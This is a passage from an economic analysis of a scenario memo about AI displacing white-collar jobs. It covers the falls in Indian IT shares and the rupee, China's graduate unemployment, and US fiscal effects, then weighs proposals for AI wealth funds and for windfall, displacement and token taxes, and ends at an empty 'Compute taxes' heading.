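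The month ended slightly better. Ventura's *Nifty IT Index Falls Nearly 20% as FPI Outflows Hit Sector* (2026) reports that the index fell 19.5% in February, its worst monthly fall since September 2008, and that foreign investors sold about 169 billion rupees of IT shares. Aishvarya Dadheech, an Indian fund manager, told Bloomberg that investors in the newer internet companies were worried more about high valuations than about AI. Foreign investors also had a reason to leave India altogether, because its stock market offers few of the chipmakers, data centres and AI laboratories that Alap Shah listed as winners.

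Share prices kept reacting to news about the speed of AI progress. In September, after AI executives called for slower development, IT shares jumped as much as 5.2% in a day, Dugar reported for Reuters. The index was still down about 21% for the year.

### Replies from the industry and from economists

The industry body Nasscom published its annual review on the day of the February fall. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) does not mention the memo, but newspapers covered the two together. Nasscom estimated that the industry's revenue would rise 6.1% to $315 billion in the financial year ending in March 2026, including $246 billion of exports, and that its workforce would grow by 2.3%. The Core wrote that investors were evidently ignoring these estimates.

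A week earlier, Nasscom's head of AI, Ankit Bose, had said that jobs would change and not disappear. Rediff's *AI provides huge opportunities to Indian firms; won't hurt business* (2026) also reports his argument that companies around the world need more people to put AI to work, and that Indian firms are good at supplying them. The review gives him some support, but less than Nasscom implied. AI revenue was an estimated $10-12 billion, under 4% of the total. According to The Core, the workforce grew from 5.82 million to 5.95 million, so an industry that once hired huge numbers of graduates added only about 130,000 jobs.

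TCS chief executive K. Krithivasan accepted part of the memo's premise. Business Today (2026) quoted him the next day as saying that employees should tell clients when AI can do a job faster or more cheaply, "even if it means it cannibalises our revenue". He expected AI to create more opportunities than it removed. His approach makes sense for a company whose rivals would make the offer anyway, and it resembles that of the memo's software suppliers, which adopt AI because they cannot risk waiting.

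Indian commentators split much as American ones did. Marcellus told its clients that parts of the memo deserved attention and others were fiction at best. Bordoloi (2026), in *A Citrini research blows the AI-doomsday bugle, crashes the market*, dismissed it as "AI apocalypse porn". The credit-rating agency ICRA, in *IT Services* (2026), published five days after the memo, called AI a structural disruptor but still forecast revenue growth of 3-4% in dollar terms for the year to March 2027.

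Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Flags Risks to India's IT Cost Advantage* reports that, before Citrini Research published its scenario, the finance ministry's yearly survey had urged India to manage the pace of AI adoption so that AI helps workers before it replaces them. V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's Chief Economic Adviser, later argued that pessimists overstate AI's power to replace Indian services. According to Business Today's *India's currency rate not justified by its fundamentals* (2026), he pointed to about 1,800 global capability centres, offices that foreign companies run for themselves in India. He wrote that an engineer who designs chips in one of them does not do the same job as a call-centre worker handling insurance claims.

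These centres weaken the memo's link between TCS and the rupee. A bank that moves work from TCS to its own office in Hyderabad reduces TCS's revenue, but India still earns the dollars. However, Nageswaran warned at an industry summit that AI seriously threatened centres doing routine, low-cost work, Outlook Business reported.

Another worry about India is closer to the memo's argument about the US. Outlook Business' *How AI's Productivity Boom Could Trigger a Consumption Crisis in India* argues that Indian households increasingly pay for their spending with credit instead of income. If engineers lost well-paid jobs, lenders would therefore be left with bad debts, and shops would have fewer customers. The country's 5.95 million technology workers are a small part of the labour force, so these job losses would hurt the big cities long before India as a whole.

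### What the exporters reported in late 2026

In the memo's scenario, contract cancellations begin to accelerate in 2027, so results from 2026 cannot refute it. They do show that AI was by then squeezing the exporters' prices more than taking away their contracts. Between the June and September quarters, revenue rose 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and did not change at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). The first three figures exclude changes in exchange rates, which had a large effect that year because the rupee was weak. Dhruvaraj's *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (2026) reported that Infosys's revenue had grown 10.7% in a year in rupees but only 1.5% without the currency effect.

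Infosys cut its growth forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.5-3% to 1-2%. Its finance chief blamed weak volumes, price competition, and clients who expected to benefit from higher productivity. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) summarises a BNP Paribas review of 15 companies that found the same pressure across the industry. Excluding acquisitions, the bank expected revenue to grow more slowly this financial year than last.

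A client can claim these savings without cancelling a contract. Suppose a contract pays for 1,000 engineers and AI lets 800 do the same work. At renewal, the client asks for a 20% lower price. If a fifth of an exporter's contracts are renewed on these terms each year, it loses 4% of its revenue annually and must win that much new work to keep its revenue from falling.

Infosys's figures suggest something like this was happening. AI work made up 10.5% of its revenue in the September quarter, up 29% in three months. Since total revenue grew by only 1.2%, the rest of the business must have shrunk by about 1.3%. Some of this shift may be existing work relabeled as AI, and EconoTimes warned that companies define AI revenue differently.

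Profits held up better than the memo would suggest. TCS kept an operating margin of 24% and Infosys one of 21%. In *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, Dhruvaraj (2026) attributed this partly to the exporters' own use of AI. Shares in the 15 companies that BNP Paribas reviewed rose by a median of 5% after the results, though they had fallen about 23% earlier in the year. TCS shares had fallen further and were down 35.7% for 2026 just before the company reported on 8 October, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).

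The exporters were also still hiring. Infosys added 4,480 employees in the quarter, bringing its total to 332,542, and took on 8,000 graduates. About one in eight of its staff leave each year, so it could have shrunk by some 40,000 in a year by not replacing them. But Ramkumar Ramamoorthy, an adviser to technology companies, cautioned in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) that most graduates join between July and December, so the increase is weak evidence of demand. He also saw no material evidence yet that AI had changed how the companies operate or employ people.

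### Why the rupee fell in 2026

The rupee did fall in 2026, but for different reasons than the memo gave. It reached a record low of 96.97 to the dollar in May and neared it again in early October. Business Today's *Rupee near record low* (2026) attributed the weakness to expensive oil, rising bond yields abroad and foreign investors taking money out. By 2 December the rupee had recovered to about 92, according to Business Today's *The rupee is back near 92 after hitting 96.9 in May* (2026).

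India's net income from services, which disappears in the memo's scenario, kept growing. It was $51.6 billion in April to June, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India's Balance of Payments during the First Quarter* (2026). In the following quarter it was $53.9 billion, about 6% more than a year earlier.

AI may also have weakened the rupee through investment flows. Nageswaran argued in May that investors were moving money out of countries without big data-centre or chip projects and into American assets to profit from the AI boom. The rupee had fallen more than 13% in two years despite India's fast growth and low foreign debt. But he also cited the Korean won, which had fallen more than 17%, and a shortage of AI projects cannot explain that fall because South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI depends on.

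The economist Raghavendra (2026) came closer to the memo's view, writing in June that currency markets were already pricing in AI's threat to India's foreign earnings. That is possible, since traders sell a currency when they expect trouble, well before exports fall, but the effect is hard to separate from that of oil prices. The central bank was more optimistic. The Tribune's *India's service trade, remittances to support current account balance in FY27* reported that the bank expected software and business services to support the current account through March 2027.

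### China's graduates and the limits on dismissal

The memo doesn't describe a crisis in China, though it credits a Chinese AI model, Alibaba's Qwen, with making shopping agents popular. Chinese readers found the memo quickly. Ruohang Feng, a software developer, soon posted an adaptation and recommended the memo as a useful thought experiment. He said it might have helped set off the fall in software shares. The financial site Wallstreetcn was still following van Geelen's trades in October.

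Chinese officials were concerned about AI and jobs before the memo appeared, and their concern had domestic causes. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not in education reached 18.9% in August 2025. Universities produced a record 12.2 million graduates that year, and the education ministry expected about 12.7 million in 2026. In January 2026, a month before the memo, the labour ministry promised measures to deal with AI's effect on employment.

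Chinese law also gives some workers a protection that the American workers in the memo lack. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. The company cited a rule that allows dismissal when circumstances change so much that a contract can no longer be carried out. The arbitrators rejected this argument, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk to its employee. Under Chinese law, compensation for unlawful dismissal is normally twice ordinary severance pay, so a worker with 15 years of service would receive about 30 months' wages instead of 15.

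Rulings like this one slow the layoff spiral by making layoffs more expensive. They do less for people looking for a first job, because employers can still shrink their workforce by not replacing people who leave. In a country with more than 12 million new graduates a year, AI could therefore raise youth unemployment without many dismissals.

The memo's argument about spending also needs adjusting for China. Households buy about 40% of output in China, compared with about 70% in the United States. If households in each country cut spending by 5%, the direct loss would be 2% of GDP in China and 3.5% in the United States. But China sells about a fifth of its output abroad, so the American slump in the memo would hurt it even if no Chinese company replaced workers with AI. Weak household spending at home would leave China with few other customers for those goods.

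A crash like the one in the memo, in which lenders rush to sell bad loans, is less likely in China because the state owns the largest banks and can tell them to extend credit. But banks would still carry the losses for years, which would leave them less money to lend to growing companies and might lower the interest savers earn.

Citadel Securities expected regulators to slow the spread of AI, but China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a 70% adoption rate by 2027. Yet the government also wants companies to keep hiring graduates. It can press state-owned firms to do so, but private companies, which provide most urban jobs, have to pay the extra wages out of their own sales.

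## The government rescue plans in the memo, and real proposals like them

In the memo's scenario, the federal government in early 2028 is collecting 12% less tax than official forecasters had projected, just as millions more people need its help. Citrini Research describes the government's revenue base as "essentially a tax on human time" because the government takes part of workers' pay through income and payroll taxes. When AI takes over the work, that pay disappears, along with the tax on it.

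Politicians in the memo are considering two bills. The "Transition Economy Act" would send money directly to displaced workers, funded by borrowing and a tax on the computing power that runs AI models. The more radical "Shared AI Prosperity Act" would give the public a claim on AI's returns and pay dividends to households. Neither has become law by June 2028.

### How much tax would disappear

When wages become profits, the government loses only the difference between its taxes on the two. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the top federal income tax rate on pay is 37%, compared with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Shareholders can bear both the corporate and capital gains taxes on the same profit, but they owe nothing on a gain until they sell, and retirement accounts and charitable endowments shelter much of the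 rest.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what these rules would collect from AI's gains. They assumed that half of the extra capital income would come from new investments, on which the tax rate is about 10%. The other half would come from existing assets and unusually high profits. On that half, companies pay 21%, and shareholders pay an effective 9% of what remains:

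1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28%

The average of 10% and 28% is 19%, which they lowered to 15% to allow for tax evasion. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income.

These rates allow a rough check of the memo's 12%. In a $30 trillion economy, a 10-point fall in the labour share moves $3 trillion from workers to owners. Taxing that money at 15% instead of 25.9% would reduce federal revenue by $327 billion a year, or nearly 7% of the $4.9 trillion total. If the gap between the two rates were 20 points, the loss would be about 12%. The gap could be that large for well-paid office workers, because the tax rate on their last dollar of pay is higher than their average rate. A recession and a 38% fall in share prices would reduce revenue further, so the memo's figure is plausible.

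The $4.9 trillion figure comes from ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that rejects worries like the memo's. In ITIF's model, the labour share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in one year before revenue dropped below the previous year's level, and growth would restore revenue to that level a year later. In the memo, the labour share falls by an average of only 2.5 points a year. But Citrini Research compares revenue with a forecast, and revenue can rise every year and still end up 12% below the forecast. ITIF's model also assumes that GDP keeps growing, whereas in the memo it does not grow in 2027. ITIF expects most displaced workers to find other jobs, and advises against redesigning the tax system for a fall in wages that may never happen.

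### What AI might do to the national debt

Economists who have modelled AI's effect on the federal budget mostly expect it to help, but less than ordinary growth would. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) projected that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by as much as $216 billion in 2030, even with a falling labour share of income. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's official forecaster, expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year. Harris, Overcash and Mehrotra of the Brookings Institution estimated that the particular features of an AI boom could offset more than half of the budget benefit of a conventional rise in productivity.

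Dynan and her colleagues looked thirty years ahead. The CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, and they asked how four versions of an AI boom would change this. The last row of the table is a variant of the fourth version:

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Jobs | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 175 |
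| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to current income | No losses | 136 |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, as pay and profits | No losses | 126 |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, as pay and profits | 2% fewer workers | 126 |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, as profits only | 6% fewer workers | 126 |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, as pay and profits | 6% fewer workers | 81 |

The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, discussed these results in August in Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, under the heading "Debt falls most when income shifts from labor to capital". The heading is misleading, because three of the four main scenarios tie for the largest fall in debt, and in two of those the labour share does not change. Debt falls further in these three than in the first because rich people pay higher tax rates. The shift to capital itself hurts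 the budget. The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second and third but ends with the same debt, because the government taxes profits so lightly. If the richest fifth received part of the gain as pay, debt would fall to 81% of GDP. Gordon and Patel rightly conclude in their text that the taxation of capital matters more to the debt than a special tax on AI.

Even these improvements may not last. In the first scenario, debt is 39 points lower than the CBO projects, but only 2 of those points come from revenue. Another 7 come from the effect of a larger economy on existing debt, net of higher interest rates, and the other 30 from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices, so retirees would fall behind workers whose pay was growing quickly. Congress has usually let much of the other spending keep up with GDP,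 and if it did so again, a large part of the saving would disappear.

None of this rules out the memo's budget crisis, because the thirty-year scenarios have steady growth and no recession. Dynan and her colleagues acknowledge that moving income to people who save a lot could leave demand too weak, but they don't model that effect. Help for displaced workers could also use up the gains. In a Yale Budget Lab study that Fortune (2026) reported on in May, productivity growth of 2.5% a year was enough to shrink the debt relative to GDP eventually, provided the government did not spend much more on people who had lost their jobs to AI.

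### Paying displaced workers

Citrini Research argues that unemployment benefits suit people who will soon return to similar work. American benefits usually replace about half of a worker's pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The memo's product manager searches for six months before she starts driving for Uber, which pays her $135,000 a year less than her old job. Her benefits would run out at about the time she started driving, so they would not make up for that lost pay.

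Wage insurance would fit her case better. Until 2022, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade offered those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. With no cap or age limit, the product manager would get $67,500 a year. Dynan and her colleagues cite evidence that the scheme substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. They add that officials would struggle to prove that AI had caused a particular job loss, so Congress might have to cover everyone who was laid off.

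The cost depends mostly on who qualifies. Paying $15,000 a year to every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Paying the same amount only to the 9.5 million extra unemployed people in the memo would cost about $143 billion. Even $50,000 each would cost $475 billion, or 1.6% of a $30 trillion economy. Both of these estimates leave out people who, like the product manager, have found worse jobs.

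The federal government could borrow that much. The narrator puts its pandemic deficits at 15% of GDP and accepts that it won't default, because it borrows in a currency it can print. He objects that AI, unlike the pandemic, isn't temporary. That is a good reason to find permanent funding eventually, but not to delay payments during a slump, when bond yields in the scenario have fallen to 3.2%.

State governments would have more trouble, because their rules require them to keep day-to-day budgets close to balanced. A state that relied on income tax would have to cut spending or raise taxes as residents lost their salaries, and either would deepen the slump. In the memo, investors begin to fear that some of these states will default. Most of these states vote Democratic, so the parties disagree about whether to rescue them.

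Gordon and Patel would start with existing taxes on capital for permanent funding. Congress could raise the rates on corporate profits and capital gains, or end the rule that cancels income tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies. Dynan and her colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would discourage saving and investment and could lead owners to move some of their money abroad.

### A public share of AI companies

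The memo's second bill would create "something between a sovereign wealth fund and a royalty". A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, which earns money when its investments do. A royalty is a cut of sales, which a company owes even if it makes no profit. Citrini Research doesn't give the size of the public's claim or explain who would manage it.

The idea of public stakes in AI is older than the memo. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched a plan to give the government shares, according to Asianet Newsable. Smith argued for public stakes two days before Citrini Research published the memo, in an essay that Dynan and her colleagues quote.

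Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious real proposal of this kind on 18 June 2026. His office's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* cites ideas from OpenAI and Anthropic as precedents and does not mention the memo. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares within 90 days, on companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. Sanders estimates that this could give every American slightly more than $1,000 a year at first, though some of the money could go to healthcare, education and housing instead.

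That payment depends on profits that many of the companies do not have. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Other investors would own the other half of each company, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. In the memo, the biggest cloud companies spend about that much on data centres in a year. If companies cut investment to pay the dividend, households would have more to spend, but total demand might not rise.

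The amount is also small compared with the problem the memo describes, at about 1.2% of a $30 trillion economy. If workers spend 80 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20 cents, moving that much from owners to workers would reverse roughly an eighth of the drop in spending caused by a 10-point fall in the labour share.

In the memo, AI companies prosper while workers lose their jobs, so a fund made up of those companies would be useful as insurance, paying the largest dividends when people most needed them. If AI disappointed investors, the dividends would shrink, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to it. The public would share any losses, because halving the fund's value would also halve a 5% payout, although Sanders's summary claims that companies, not the government, would bear them.

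Alaska's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Alaska built it with oil money and spread its investments widely, while Sanders's fund would have to keep shares in a single industry. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are a poor fit for this kind of fund because they differ so much from the industries that usually finance one.

Sanders also wants the fund to have control over companies' decisions, which the memo's bill does not mention. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list provided by Congress, and the commission would vote the fund's shares. Sanders said it could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. But it would also have to keep the fund financially sound, and blocking a profitable use of AI could reduce the dividends. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create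 seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* reported that the commission would have "sweeping influence" over the AI industry and the wider American economy.

Dynan and her colleagues see three arguments for public ownership over higher taxes on profits. A future Congress would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate, people might regard a dividend as their own income rather than redistribution, and companies that try to avoid taxes have a strong incentive to pay their shareholders. They also see practical problems, starting with what counts as an AI company. Sanders would require AI companies with other businesses to split them off within 90 days, which would be very hard for a company that uses AI in most of its products.

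### What AI companies have offered

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026, which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The company could start it by donating some of its own shares. In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake, cited a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting 5% from each leading company. That would be a tenth of what Sanders wants:

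| Proposal | Public stake | Yearly payment per person | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo's Shared AI Prosperity Act | Not given | Not given | Fictional, and not law by June 2028 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | About $1,000 | Introduced in June 2026, not law |
| Altman's suggestion | 5% | About $100 | Under discussion in July 2026 |

The $100 figure assumes the same companies take part and the fund also pays out 5% a year. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that industry supporters had discussed stakes of 1-5%, and at 1% the payment would be about $20. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said Altman "was not enthusiastic" about giving up half.

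Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and named investment accounts for every citizen as another option.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want the government as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned 5% of a company would lose money by regulating it strictly. Sanders's bill bans the use of his fund for bailouts, but Congress could still pass another law allowing them.

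### The memo's deadlock and the real one

In the memo, the right calls the transfers Marxism and warns that taxing computing power would give China the lead in AI. The left fears that AI companies will help write the tax to suit themselves. Some politicians worry about deficits, others about cutting spending too early, and the approaching presidential election makes agreement harder. Protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. The narrator concludes that "the real villain is time", because AI improves faster than governments can respond.

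The real debate in 2026 was less neatly divided by party. President Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", and NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that his officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies. The government already owned shares in the chipmaker Intel, and those shares had roughly quadrupled in value. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made one of the sharpest objections, warning that government ownership and control of AI could lead to a "CCP-style social credit system", Fortune (2026) reported. On the left, Wilkins and Tucker's (2026) *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* defended government stakes in companies for their civic benefits.

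Agreement on the general idea had not produced a law. Roll Call considered Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that the size of the stakes in Trump's plan was unclear. In October, Cameron still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told The Center Square in July that he had seen no sign of Congress addressing AI's effects on taxes and spending.

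He and his co-authors suggest avoiding the delay by passing laws now that take effect only if conditions worsen. Support for laid-off workers could begin automatically if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government could start buying shares if capital's part of national income rose far enough. Payments triggered at 6% unemployment, for example, would start before the rate reached the memo's 10.2%. But an unemployment trigger could miss a slump in which people like the product manager quickly take worse jobs, so a trigger based on wages might work better. If the government waited for capital's share of income to rise before buying shares, investors would probably have already pushed up the price of AI companies, and the public would pay more for the same stake. Dynan and her colleagues also suggest that the government could begin with small purchases straight away.

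## Alap Shah's windfall tax and other ways to tax AI

The politicians in the memo argue over a tax on computing power. Alap Shah, the memo's co-author, suggested a different tax on 24 February, two days after publication. He told Bloomberg TV that governments should consider taxing incremental or windfall gains from AI, because rising unemployment would otherwise reduce consumer spending, the Taipei Times reported. He described a scenario in which 5% of white-collar workers lose their jobs within 18 months. If half of America's roughly 160 million workers are white-collar, as the memo claims, that means about 4 million job losses, less than half the increase in unemployment in the memo.

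### Shah's proposal and his later plan

Shah did not give a rate, define what counted as a gain or say who would pay. Invezz's *Citrini report co-author urges AI tax after report sparks sell-off* (2026) reported that he saw chipmakers, data centres and AI labs as the main winners, so they would be the obvious companies to tax. His own fund held chip shares and might have borne some of the cost.

Shah gave more detail in the third part of his series, which proposes an "American Prosperity Compact", according to Hidden Forces. *The Compact Is the Cage*, a hostile reply by a novelist who accepts Shah's diagnosis, describes a "value-added" tax on companies and a "displacement tax" that rises as they replace workers with AI. The money would support displaced workers and pay every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's fund does. By this account, Shah also wants looser occupational licensing and more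 energy production, and he accepts that his plan would raise his own taxes.

An ordinary value-added tax applies to a company's sales minus its purchases from other businesses. Suppose the memo's example company sells $120 million of services a year. If its AI spending rises from $5 million to $20 million, its value added falls from $115 million to $100 million, but the $15 million difference becomes value added by its AI supplier and that supplier's own suppliers. If all these companies are in the same country, the total that the government can tax does not shrink when AI replaces workers. Such a tax would largely solve the problem of government revenue depending on "human time".

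The displacement tax is harder to design. A company that lays off 300 people would owe it, but a new rival that had never hired them would not, so the tax would favour start-ups built around AI. The novelist expects small companies to suffer instead, because they cannot afford tax lawyers. Exempting small companies would answer that objection but give start-ups an even bigger advantage over established companies.

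According to the same reply, Shah concedes that his plan needs "stronger global tax coordination", and any country that refused to join could attract companies' profits. He argues that a moderately higher rate would not deter much investment when AI offers such large opportunities. His argument is more convincing for data centres than for profits, which companies can often move abroad on paper.

### What two taxes would take from one company

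In Citrini Research's example, a company cuts its payroll by $30 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, which adds $15 million to its profit. Federal payroll taxes take 15.3% of wages, split equally between employer and worker. The government therefore loses about $4.6 million a year in payroll tax, before accounting for the cap on wages subject to the largest of these taxes. It also loses income tax on the same wages.

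| | Yearly revenue | Company's gain from automating, after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 20% tax on the extra profit | $3 million | $12 million |
| 20% tax on all AI spending | $4 million | $12 million |

Neither tax alone would replace the lost payroll tax, though the ordinary 21% corporate tax could collect another $3.15 million from the extra profit. The company keeps $12 million in both rows. A quarter of the $4 million falls on AI the company already used before the layoffs, so automating adds only $3 million of that tax.

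The two taxes differ when automation barely pays. Suppose another company could replace $30 million of payroll with $27 million of AI. A 20% profit tax would take $600,000 of its $3 million gain, and it would still automate. A 20% tax on the AI would cost $5.4 million and turn the gain into a loss, so the company would keep its staff. A profit tax takes a share of whatever a company gains, so it does not change which option pays more. With a tax on AI spending, automation pays only if:

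AI spending × (1 + tax rate) < payroll saved

At 20%, the tax saves jobs only where AI costs more than about 83% of the pay it replaces. In the memo, AI does the product manager's work for 1/75 of her pay, so the tax rate would have to exceed 7,400% to save her job.

The $15 million gain leaves out about $2.3 million that the company saves on its half of the payroll tax. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, calls this saving "functionally a tax break" for automation in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026). A tax of about 15% on the extra AI spending would cancel the saving.

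A higher rate could also limit layoffs that hurt companies as a group. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with seven competitors, a 20% tax on AI would reduce automation only from 65% of tasks to 59%. Reaching 35%, the level that is best for the companies together, would take a 100% tax.

### Windfall taxes

A windfall tax applies to profit above a normal return on the money invested:

tax = rate × (profit − normal return × capital)

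Suppose a chipmaker with $100 billion of capital earns $10 billion a year. It invests another $100 billion, and demand for AI lifts its profit to $30 billion, an incremental gain of $20 billion. If a normal return is 10%, a normal profit on $200 billion would be $20 billion, so the windfall is only $10 billion. A 20% tax would raise $4 billion from the incremental gain or $2 billion from the windfall, so the revenue would depend heavily on which of Shah's two terms the law used. If the law set the normal return at 12%, the tax on the windfall would drop to $1.2 billion.

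Shareholders bear most of the cost of a windfall tax. In theory, they would have made the same investment for a normal return, so Gordon and Patel expect a tax on a true windfall to leave investment and the use of AI unchanged. But a normal return is difficult to define for risky companies. For example, investors might put $1 billion into each of ten start-ups, of which nine fail and the tenth returns $12 billion. The tenth seems to have made a windfall of roughly $11 billion, but the investors have made only 20% on their $10 billion. A 20% tax on that $11 billion would leave them with $9.8 billion, less than they put in.

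*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not yet profitable. Established technology companies make large profits but use tax breaks to reduce their tax bills. Ramzanali cites estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that Microsoft's effective federal tax rate was 2.4%, compared with the official 21%.

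Companies can also move profits abroad. Suppose an American company that earns $10 billion a year transfers the rights to its AI model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pays the subsidiary $8 billion a year to use the model. Only $2 billion remains for the American government to tax. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax with higher rates for the most profitable companies, building on existing international plans for a minimum tax. This would leave companies with fewer places to move their profits, but like Shah's plan, it depends on international cooperation.

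### Ordinary taxes on capital income

If Congress instead raised existing taxes on profits, dividends and capital gains, it would not have to decide which companies count as AI companies or how much of their profit is a windfall. This is an advantage because the gains may not go to the labs. In the memo's example, the $15 million goes to a company that only uses AI. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* raises the same problem with public stakes in AI labs, since most of the profit could go to the labs' suppliers or customers.

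Shareholders would pay first. If they then invested less, workers could bear part of the cost through lower productivity and wages.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, prefers to fix the existing tax system. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), he told the Wall Street Journal that companies pay less total tax if they replace workers with machines, and suggested that correcting this could do more good than taxing computing. But a higher profit tax would not correct it, because the example company would still save its $2.3 million in payroll tax by automating. Congress would have to cut payroll taxes or tax the machines that replace workers.

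Some tax breaks for equipment also favour AI. Ramzanali's examples include bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. On $100 million of servers, that deduction saves $21 million of tax. If the deduction were spread evenly over five years, the saving would be worth about $18 million at an 8% interest rate. Ending this tax break would therefore raise the cost of the servers by about 3%, too little to change many decisions about staff.

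Gordon and Patel point out that many economists would prefer a broad consumption tax, which applies to income from capital when its owner spends it. This would discourage saving less. But owners who spend only 20 cents of each dollar would pay little for years, while workers who spend nearly everything they earn would pay sooner.

### Token taxes

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies already bill many customers by the token. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose adding a percentage tax to that bill. At 10%, an AI company that sold $1 million of tokens would owe $100,000. It would pay the country where the customer uses the AI, so Greece or Argentina could collect tax from an American company with no offices or data centres there.

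Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses use to make other products. This follows the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. As Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* reports, they compare taxing AI computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", because the tax would raise the cost of everything businesses make with AI.

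The exemption protects useful business applications, but it would also cover the example company's entire $20 million of AI spending. Irwin and colleagues class their proposal as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage of machines over people. With the exemption, it could raise money from people who use AI at home, but it would give an employer no reason to keep its staff. A tax that discouraged layoffs would have to cover business use, and would then have the drawbacks that Korinek and Lockwood warn about.

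Tokens are easy to bill but hard to audit. Different models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language. An AI company could under-report the count, hide tokens that its model used for reasoning, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sold. Irwin and colleagues suggest three steps. The cloud company that runs the model would compare its own records with the AI company's figures. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for an average use of that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers.

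The first two checks still depend on unsolved research problems, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge. For now, the tax would require inspections that could expose trade secrets, so AI companies have good reason to resist them. The first check would also be weak for a company like Google, which runs its own models in its own data centres and would be auditing itself.

Users can also avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines. Nobody sells them tokens, so there is no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips, which would help governments find the largest users but might miss a company that needed only a few chips.

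AI companies would pay the tax first, but they may pass much of it on to customers through higher prices. A customer that saves millions by using AI will probably accept a 10% price increase, while one with a small budget might stop using it. Competition from untaxed open-weight models would limit how much of the tax the companies could pass on.

Gordon and Patel object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. They also argue that it cannot both raise a lot of money and greatly reduce the use of AI. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI before tax. If a 10% tax reduced that spending by 5%, it would raise $9.5 billion and save few jobs. If a 100% tax reduced it by 90%, it would raise only $10 billion, and customers would lose most of the benefits of AI.

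### Compute taxes

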